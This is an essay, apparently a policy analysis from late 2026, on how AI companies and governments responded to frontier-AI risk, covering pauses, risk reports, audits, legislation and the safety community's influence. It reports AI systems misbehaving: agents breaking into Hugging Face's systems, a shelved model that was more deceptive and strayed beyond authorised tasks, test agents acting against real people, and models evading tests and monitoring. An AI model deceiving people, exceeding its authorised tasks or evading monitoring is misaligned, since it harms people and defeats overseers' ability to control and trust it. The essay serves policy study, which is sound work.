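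Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, one improved and four got worse. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but two years later the Future of Life Institute was still urging them to publish a full framework.

The graders are strict. The Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, and several panel members have warned publicly about extinction. A different panel might have given every company a higher grade, but strict grading can't explain the large differences between companies. All nine face competition, yet Anthropic scores eight times as many points as Mistral, so competitive incentives evidently leave managers some choice about how careful to be.

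Figures on money and staff are scarce and hard to compare, partly because the same engineer may work on making a model both safer and more useful. OpenAI made the clearest pledge in July 2023, when it promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the team responsible for this research in May 2024, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

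### OpenAI stops, twice

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that OpenAI had left safety work undone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had monitored the training runs it thought riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Immediately after the incident, it stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Under the new rules, staff who receive an alert are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

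The two-week training pause that followed had a second cause. On 7 August the company decided that its next model, Astra, might become its first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed this. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required safeguards during development, and OpenAI paused much of Astra's training and testing while it tightened them. This is a fair example of a voluntary rule constraining the company that wrote it, though the rule only delayed Astra, which OpenAI had released by 11 September.

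OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection. During the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

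The shelving is probably the best evidence for the optimists in OpenAI's 2026 record. The pauses followed accidents, but a test result was enough for the company to shelve a finished product, at a time when no federal law required the test. The loss to OpenAI was moderate, however, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI also wrote in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The documentation should cover the technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of any misaligned behaviour. OpenAI hopes such documents will grow into full safety cases. Since November it has also required a review before a model passes from research to staff use and another before release. But when a company writes and judges its own safety case, its managers decide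 how strict to be. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing the leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, which would be a more demanding change than adding documentation.

### Outsiders inspect Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than its rivals in letting others criticise its reasoning. In October 2025, before any of the incidents of 2026, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low, though not negligible, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They published it with a review by the evaluation group METR and described the exercise as practice for obligations the company may later have under its own policy. Early in 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

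By August Anthropic had become less confident. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It had also disclosed a gap in one of its misuse filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A company that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to volunteer that, but the gap also shows that a well-rated safety team can miss a flaw in its own safeguards for that long.

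Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

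That verdict is less reassuring than "low" suggests, because it rests partly on the models' weakness, which progress will remove. If METR is right, Anthropic will need much better evidence for the other parts of the argument within a few model generations. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, even of a damaging sentence.

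Later reviewers saw more evidence but could publish less of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI systems speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and may even be a safety reason for redacting it, but competition between developers is also why inspection is necessary, and here it limits what inspectors can tell the public.

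Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Amodei had compared evaluators placed inside AI companies to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at the companies, and that Anthropic can end their access at any time. METR's October review shows that such evaluators can still be blunt, but unlike bank supervisors, they can't make a company act on what they find.

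OpenAI has since invited assessors from four groups, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules on conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and disputes, which address part of Gyges's complaint. Outside testers have also found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its agents, and the company has closed some of them.

Rules about access matter less if staff are afraid to use them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated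 with it. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence is private. A company can have a legitimate rule about secrets and still enforce it in a way that frightens people who haven't broken it. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. If so, whatever the three did, OpenAI may hear about the next problem later than it otherwise would.

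### Agreeing to slow down

The natural solution to the problem in the payoff table is for both companies to be careful together. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that each endorsement depended on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to slow or pause first, or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

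In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects this to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the disclosures about escaped agents. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company with that shortage loses a little less by training fewer models, since it can use the chips to serve customers.

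OpenAI made a more definite proposal on 30 November. It wants developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show at each limit that their safeguards are adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground, while common rules would let each developer know what its rivals must do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

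The two leading rivals are now arguing in public about how to measure a limit, which is further than most people expected them to get, though they haven't agreed on one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the science isn't yet good enough to verify such commitments. Cotra, who helped METR investigate the July attack, writes that companies' claims about safety are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants them to first publish far more evidence, and then develop common standards that somebody enforces on all of them.

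An agreement among competitors to produce less also looks a lot like a cartel. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout complains that AI companies want immunity from the laws against collusion, their own regulator, and an end to state AI laws. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to a stronger charge, that the companies invented the danger for profit. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent at 10 percent or higher.

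Alexander is convincing about the warnings, but Teachout's point still holds, because executives can sincerely fear their product and prefer the remedy that suits their shareholders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* at least concedes that developers can't manage the pace among themselves, and asks governments to change developers' incentives and help with monitoring.

### How much of this was voluntary?

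Hardly any of these steps was a legal requirement. That doesn't mean that the companies took them free of pressure.

| Step | What came before it | Did officials ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | No major incident | No |
| Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The company's own tests | No |
| OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic | Yes |
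| OpenAI's August pause | The break-in at Hugging Face | No |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model's access to the internet | No |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | No |
| Monitoring teams and outside auditors, due by 31 December | The White House accord | Yes, without penalties |

Anthropic took the first two steps with the least outside pressure. Amodei lists other steps that cost his company money, such as supporting California's SB 53, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and aggressively filtering requests about biology. He was replying to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had compiled a list of Anthropic's retreats and of its efforts to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly, though he suspects other considerations left the company little choice in several cases.

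The pauses are harder to classify. In the payoff table, a company that skips its testing loses an average of 6 from an accident, but it saves 5 and takes 15 from its rival. If it expected to lose more than 20, it would test whatever its rival did. A first attack on another company could easily raise the expected loss that far, because customers, judges and legislators would be much less forgiving of a second. California did not sue OpenAI until November, so the suit can't have caused the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers would have seen the risk in July.

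This would explain why a company that had wanted its rivals to stop too later stopped alone. It also fits Cotra's account, which names two companies that slowed their training after the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems. But they are also among the most open developers, and a less open company might have had incidents, or even slowed down, without telling anyone. If the companies are cautious because they fear a second accident, their caution may fade after a year or two without one.

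New laws have had a more mixed effect. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how it meets California's law and the European code, and said its older framework still goes beyond what the law requires. Other companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Yet the same companies weakened their pledges to pause, which no law required them to make. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

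California's law may even encourage AI companies to promise less. Large developers must follow whatever framework they publish, so breaking a bold pledge, which used to be merely embarrassing, can now bring a fine. Legislators could keep companies from promising too little by setting a minimum standard, such as the conditions under which a developer must stop training.

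## Would the response have come without the people who were already worried?

OpenAI and Anthropic took many precautions that no law required, and several governments acted before any catastrophe. But people who already feared an AI catastrophe may have prompted this response. If they wrote the rules, ran the tests and briefed the officials, the response might shrink without them.

Barnett thought the people who were already worried had mattered little. He wrote in November 2023 that the timing of that year's measures suggested that impressive new language models, rather than any special push from effective altruists, had caused them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

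The timing partly supports him. Researchers had warned about advanced AI for well over a decade without any government founding a safety institute, and within a year of ChatGPT's release two governments had announced one. Long-standing warnings alone can't explain such a sudden change. But the campaigning had also been growing. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a funder that gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, began paying for a scheme to place fellows in Washington. Late that year it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. ChatGPT's release may explain when governments acted, but it doesn't explain how the conditions for their response developed.

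### Problems, solutions and politics

Kingdon, the political scientist who coined the term "focusing event", offers a way to separate the two influences. He argued in 1984 that a major policy change needs three things at once: officials paying attention to a problem, a workable solution, and politicians with the motive and opportunity to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that the solution often has to come first. Attention shifts quickly, but a serious proposal can take years to develop, so officials who start looking for ideas during a crisis are usually too late. Advocates therefore prepare their proposals in advance. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, repeats Kingdon's comparison of them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

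*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes the years after ChatGPT in much the same way. Groups worried about frontier AI worked hard to use the opportunity they saw, though Leicht thought it proved too small for their ambitions. If that is right, Barnett's claim should be split in two, because visible progress may have created the demand for action while the people who were already worried supplied much of the content.

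But demand and supply are not fully separate. Kingdon thought officials may keep attending to a problem only if they know somebody has a solution. His model is also loose enough to fit many histories, and Cairney complains that most scholars apply it superficially. The model is more useful for sorting the evidence than for proving causation.

### Where four measures came from

The British institute began as a taskforce to which the government committed £100 million in April 2023. The next month the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised them by asking why they had signed the statement on extinction risk organised by the Center for AI Safety. The taskforce already existed, so the statement can't explain why Britain set it up, but it helps explain why Sunak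 wanted to talk about extreme risks. TIME also reports that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the companies' leaders, had helped to design the taskforce.

In June the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Two months earlier he had warned in a Financial Times essay of a race to "God-like AI". When he arrived, his department employed one researcher on frontier AI. By September the taskforce's advisers included Bengio and Christiano, and some of its new staff had worked at the Center for AI Safety or at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control misaligned models. Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) lists both groups as partners, along with RAND, a research institute, and ARC Evals, which later became METR. But the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, was also an adviser, and techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions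 of the AI Safety Institute* names several ordinary companies among the partners. Worried researchers filled many of the technical posts in a project that politicians and security officials also wanted.

The first safety frameworks depended on them even more. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about AI's dangers founded Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor. When Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, it thanked ARC Evals for helping to develop the commitments. Meta, which has much weaker ties to this community, published its framework 17 months later, in February 2025, shortly before the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. By then it could copy several other companies' frameworks. Mistral still had no full framework in 2026, which suggests not every company would have written one eventually.

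In California, the state senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, reports his view that the issue came to him organically, from people in San Francisco who worked on AI. Office of Senator Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* names three sponsors of SB 1047:

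- the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety
- Encode Justice, a youth group
- Economic Security California, a progressive group that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster

Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, claims that the Center for AI Safety effectively drafted the bill and received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. It also quotes Calvin, who worked for the Center's lobbying arm, as saying that the Center created that arm after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for help. So, as Kingdon would expect, a legislator went looking for a solution and people already worried about AI had one ready. But Wiener had learned of the problem partly from the same community, at evening discussions about AI in San Francisco.

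After the veto, Newsom gave the subject to a working group whose leaders came from universities and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had argued publicly against SB 1047. The next bill, SB 53, therefore depended less on campaigners, but it still relied on them. The California Legislature (2025) names three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53, and Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a campaign that lasted several years. The Office of Senator Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* explains that the bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Those commitments grew out of the early frameworks, so ideas from ARC Evals and Anthropic became law through the companies.

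People who were already worried also founded the main outside evaluators. METR began inside a research centre that Christiano had co-founded, and Redwood Research, founded in 2021, relied heavily on funding from Open Philanthropy. Hobbhahn, who wrote a 2022 story in which the public quickly forgot AI disasters, co-founded Apollo Research in 2023. CEPA says METR specialises in testing whether models can copy themselves, and Apollo in deceptive and scheming behaviour. Ordinary security firms mostly test whether an outsider can break into a system, so they had less reason to develop such tests.

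Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 intrusion without help from the people who were already worried, as any competent security team might have. But METR and Redwood worked out why the agents had cooperated, and it is hard to say who else would have had the skills and the company's permission to do that within weeks.

### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico described the same network in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that the article says Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, with nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader,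 Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Critics saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the fellows might help write laws that affected both companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to speculative dangers would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the largest companies from competition.

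Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Both pointed to other organisations that pay for technology fellows in Congress. But Politico found a 2022 document saying the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

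The fellows' influence has a limit. A ready proposal and friends in the right offices have not been enough to get a law on frontier models through Congress. A RAND researcher said in April 2023 that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff.

The White House may have been more receptive. The Daily Beast claims that RAND, which had taken millions from Open Philanthropy, heavily shaped Biden's executive order. That matters because the order was Barnett's main example of society responding by default. Biden's alarm at fake pictures of himself could explain why he wanted an order, but not why his administration used it to ask companies whether their models could copy themselves.

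### What happened where few people were worried?

A better test would compare places with and without campaigners. Nobody can run that experiment, but some responses to AI owed little to people who feared catastrophe:

| Response | Who pressed for it | What it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | The privacy regulator | Personal data and children's access |
| China's rules for chatbots, 2023 | The internet regulator | Mostly forbidden content |
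| America's Take It Down Act, 2025 | Victims of fake pornography and their families | Intimate pictures |
| American votes on data centres, 2026 | Local residents | Electricity bills, water and pollution |

In all four cases people responded to AI without much prompting, but none of the responses addressed loss of control. That is partly because I chose cases that had little to do with catastrophe. Still, regulators and voters did act without the worried community. It's difficult to find a measure against loss of control in which that community had no part.

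Comparing countries is also hard because they copy each other. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more safety institutes in the two years after Britain's, including ones in Japan and Singapore. Neither country has a large movement against AI catastrophe, but each had a British example to follow. A government's response in Tokyo can therefore look spontaneous even if the idea came from a few researchers in California and London.

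The Trump administration's actions are harder to credit mainly to campaigners, because it certainly wasn't trying to please effective altruists. In November 2025 its AI adviser, David Sacks, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by wealthy donors. Seven months later the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, and in September 2026 it asked six companies to hire outside auditors.

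Yet officials learned about Mythos early because Anthropic had tested its hacking ability, held it back and explained why. A less worried company might have released the model, leaving officials to discover its abilities from the first attacks. Some of AI's dangers do become visible as the technology improves, as Barnett assumed, but others become visible only when somebody looks for them, and the people who look hardest are often those who were already worried.

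### What do voters want?

Sacks supported his accusation by comparing opinion in China, where 83 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, with opinion in the United States, where 39 percent did (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Donors to AI safety have spent much more in America than in China, but the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about.

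Opinion research mostly supports Adelstein's view. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while warnings about extinction had become more common. Small changes in a question can produce large changes in the answers, but if the fall is real, the warnings can't be what keeps the public anxious.

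By October 2026, AP-NORC's poll had found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. That result doesn't show legislators which measures people want, because someone who fears for her job and someone who fears extinction can give the same answer. Support for a specific measure also depends on how the poll describes it. Opponents of SB 1047 ran a poll that described the bill in much harsher terms than the neutral description that supporters and opponents later agreed on. Given the neutral description in 2024, Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent.

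Votes on data centres show more clearly what people will act on. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Some town meetings about data centres have drawn so many people that they had to move outdoors.

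These voters noticed their rising electricity bills without help from philosophers. But their votes would stop a careful company's data centre as readily as a careless one's, and a company that loses one site can build at another. Their votes might slow AI a little without making anyone test a model. Safety campaigners could try to ally with these voters, as the sponsors of SB 1047 did with the actors' union. That might bring votes, but also demands unrelated to catastrophe.

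Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These were opening sums in the midterm campaign, not final totals, but they gave the safety side only about a fifth as much money as its opponents.

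The lobbying has been uneven in Europe too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI as civil society did. If the worried people disappeared, politicians would still hear from the companies' lobbyists as well as responding to what they saw themselves, and fewer people would contradict the lobbyists.

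### Who would have done the work instead?

Economists and effective altruists use the idea of replaceability to judge how much difference a person makes. If a surgeon leaves a hospital, it hires the next-best applicant, so her contribution is only the amount by which she was better. Somebody who founds an organisation that nobody had planned has no obvious replacement. The same reasoning applies to groups, and for the worried community the likeliest substitutes differ from one kind of work to another:

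| Work | Likeliest substitute | Probable difference |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | Intelligence agencies and existing regulators | More on hacking and weapons, less on deception |
| Safety frameworks | Ordinary product-safety policies, later government rules | A year or more later, with vaguer danger thresholds |
| California's bills | Bills on fake images, jobs and discrimination | As many AI laws, but fewer about catastrophe |
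| Outside evaluators | Security firms and university researchers | Good tests for break-ins, later tests for scheming |

These are guesses, but the record gives some support to most of them. Trump's June order, which came from officials with security and financial concerns, covered hacking and left out deception. Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. American states passed many laws on familiar harms without help from the Center for AI Safety.

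A delay can matter more than it seems because Kingdon's policy windows close. A proposal that was only ready in 2025 might have missed the attention of 2023. But AI has kept producing new windows. Mythos and the July attack each opened one, so a proposal that missed the 2023 window could have used a later one.

Without the worried people, the response might not have been worse in every way. Raji could be right that they crowded out rules on harms that were already happening, and Sacks's attack shows that their involvement gave opponents a convenient target. Different campaigners might have built broader support.

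The answer also depends on when one imagines them disappearing. If they had all disappeared in November 2022, their research, their proposals and many of their students would have remained, so others could have continued their work. If they had never existed, AI might have developed differently. Fear of dangerous AI was one reason for founding OpenAI, Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and several of OpenAI's most worried employees left to start Anthropic. Without these people, the response to ChatGPT might have been weaker, or ChatGPT might have come later.

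The evidence therefore supports Barnett on the demand for action. After ChatGPT, governments would very probably have regulated AI in some way without effective altruists, since several did. But the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that they would have required tests for deception or prepared for loss of control around the same time. In the four histories, worried people did that work, but this doesn't prove that nobody else would have done it.

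### Are the warnings part of the response?

Schubert's argument can still hold if people who were already worried prompted the response, as long as the aim is only to forecast the danger. The staff of METR and the sponsors of SB 53 are among the people whose efforts he thought forecasters underrate. A forecaster who leaves them out will be too pessimistic, for the same reason as one who leaves out voters and regulators.

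Their warnings also work as self-defeating predictions. The company heads signed the statement about extinction, and Sunak then asked them about it and obtained a promise of early access to their models. Hobbhahn predicted that people would pay too little attention to misbehaving AI, then helped to build an organisation that draws attention to it. If things go well, his story will look like an example of sleepwalk bias, even though his own work helped make it wrong.

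To decide whether they can stop working on AI's dangers, the people who were already worried need to know how governments and companies would respond without them. If humanity usually responds to dangers in time because people like them raise the alarm, its record is no reason for them to stop. Barnett wanted them to keep working, but on the problems that others wouldn't solve.

The list of those problems can change as institutions learn. Britain's institute now has enough technical staff to survive the departure of its early advisers. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped government offices would one day have enough experts of their own to make fellowships like Horizon's unnecessary.

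## Is the response fast and strong enough?

Governments and companies have acted, but whether they have done enough depends largely on how hard alignment is, and nobody knows that yet.

### How much would be enough?

The table describes three levels of difficulty, though the truth could lie anywhere between them.

| Alignment is | What happens in training | What would probably be enough | What exists in December 2026 |
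|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Faults show up in tests, and training removes them | Thorough tests before release, incident reports, liability for harm | Most of this at the leading companies, much less at others |
| Moderately hard | Training removes many faults and hides some | All of the above, plus containment, constant monitoring, outside checks before staff use a model, and a power to stop | Some of this, mostly voluntary in the United States |
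| Very hard | No known method gives very capable systems reliable aims | A halt or strict limits that rivals can verify, until the science improves | Proposals |

If alignment is easy, most of the remaining danger comes from carelessness. OpenAI wasn't monitoring every training run in July, and several of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded have hardly any safety framework. Ordinary regulation could fix both problems. It would also have to deal with misuse, since a model that does what its users want will also help criminals.

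If alignment is moderately hard, the risk of disaster depends heavily on how well each safeguard works. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous hidden fault. If tests catch 80 percent of these faults and containment stops 80 percent of the rest, each new model has a 0.4 percent chance of causing a disaster, or about 4 percent over ten models. Now suppose models learn to recognise tests and evade monitoring, so that tests catch only 30 percent of the faults and containment stops half of the rest. The chance rises to 3.5 percent for each model and about 30 percent over ten. A company's safety framework could list the same tests and containment measures in both cases.

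Existing rules do little to show which case is closer to the truth. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop a company. The FRONTIER Act would fill some of these gaps in the United States, but a commentator in *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart". It would let officials see more of what companies do but would not set a standard for how safe a model must be.

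If alignment is very hard, no government has come close to an adequate response. The AI researcher David Krueger helped set up Britain's institute and later dismissed many of the methods in use as "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. He wants governments to work together to end the race to superintelligence. If he is right about the methods, better tests would help mainly by convincing governments that they need to end the race. So far the United States and China have agreed only on a channel for handling incidents, and the leading companies are still arguing about how to measure a limit.

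Existing precautions may still be adequate for current models, but mainly because those models have limited abilities, as METR judged in its review of Anthropic.

### Eighteen months of progress

Most duties in the SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious of the federal bills, would start 18 months after it passed. Officials would need some of that time to write standards and hire evaluators, but AI would improve a great deal in the meantime.

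The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, the best score would rise about 21 points in 18 months. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The duties would therefore first apply to models about four such advances beyond the ones legislators knew when they voted.

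Another trend is much steeper. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it kept doubling at that rate for 18 months, it would grow 64-fold.

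Both calculations assume that the trend will continue, the habit Schubert blamed for sleepwalk bias. People can change the trend, as OpenAI did slightly when it paused training and shelved a model. Fable 5.2, however, scored above the trend, so the estimate of 21 points may be too low. The same rise in the index can also bring different amounts of danger. A model could gain 21 points by getting better at mathematics and be no harder to control, while another might gain three points and learn to recognise when people are testing it.

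The 64-fold figure is less certain. Efficiency had doubled only about three times when Jaffe and Sherburn published, so the figure extends the trend almost twice as far into the future as the data go back. A 64-fold gain would also make AI about 147 times as efficient as the best expert, but good researchers may not waste nearly enough computing power for that to be possible. Even if the trend held, research as a whole would speed up far less. If experiments take up half of a project's time, running them 64 times as fast would shorten the project by slightly less than half, because the rest would take as long as before.

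Still, 18 months is a long time compared with the gaps between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, it would release eight or nine more models before the duties began.

Congress also still has to pass the Act. By 19 November its sponsors had published only an outline and were still asking experts for comments, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). If the Act became law at the end of 2027, most of its duties would start in mid-2029. If the trend continued, the best model would by then score about 36 points above the current record.

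Even that date could slip. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still lacked a settled definition four years later. Khan also argues that a requirement to test models before release binds companies only to the extent that the responsible agency can test them. The SAFE AI Act would avoid part of the delay by letting officials issue emergency orders almost at once, but the officials would need to know which models were dangerous.

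### Can the testers keep up?

On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that AI progress had "outpaced several practices" for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially because risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute offered to help companies work out better practices, which might later become formal standards, but said it wasn't seeking to impose requirements on them.

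An agency that reports new problems can ask for more money. But the statement was also awkward for the institute, which had reported in August that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. That is quick for a government body, although for several weeks Britain's main tester could not run some of its most important tests.

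Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Good testers can therefore find real faults, but they are less certain to find all of them. In December the institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warned that the effectiveness of many monitoring techniques is poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

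Several plans depend on private auditors, who have similar problems. The White House accord requires six companies to hire auditors, and in September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm that the companies were slowing down. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

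Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor mainly needs to talk to the staff, and that a million documents are as useless to her as none. But an auditor who has a desk at the company and goes to its Friday drinks may befriend the staff and become reluctant to criticise them. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since only someone with the same expertise can check each developer's work.

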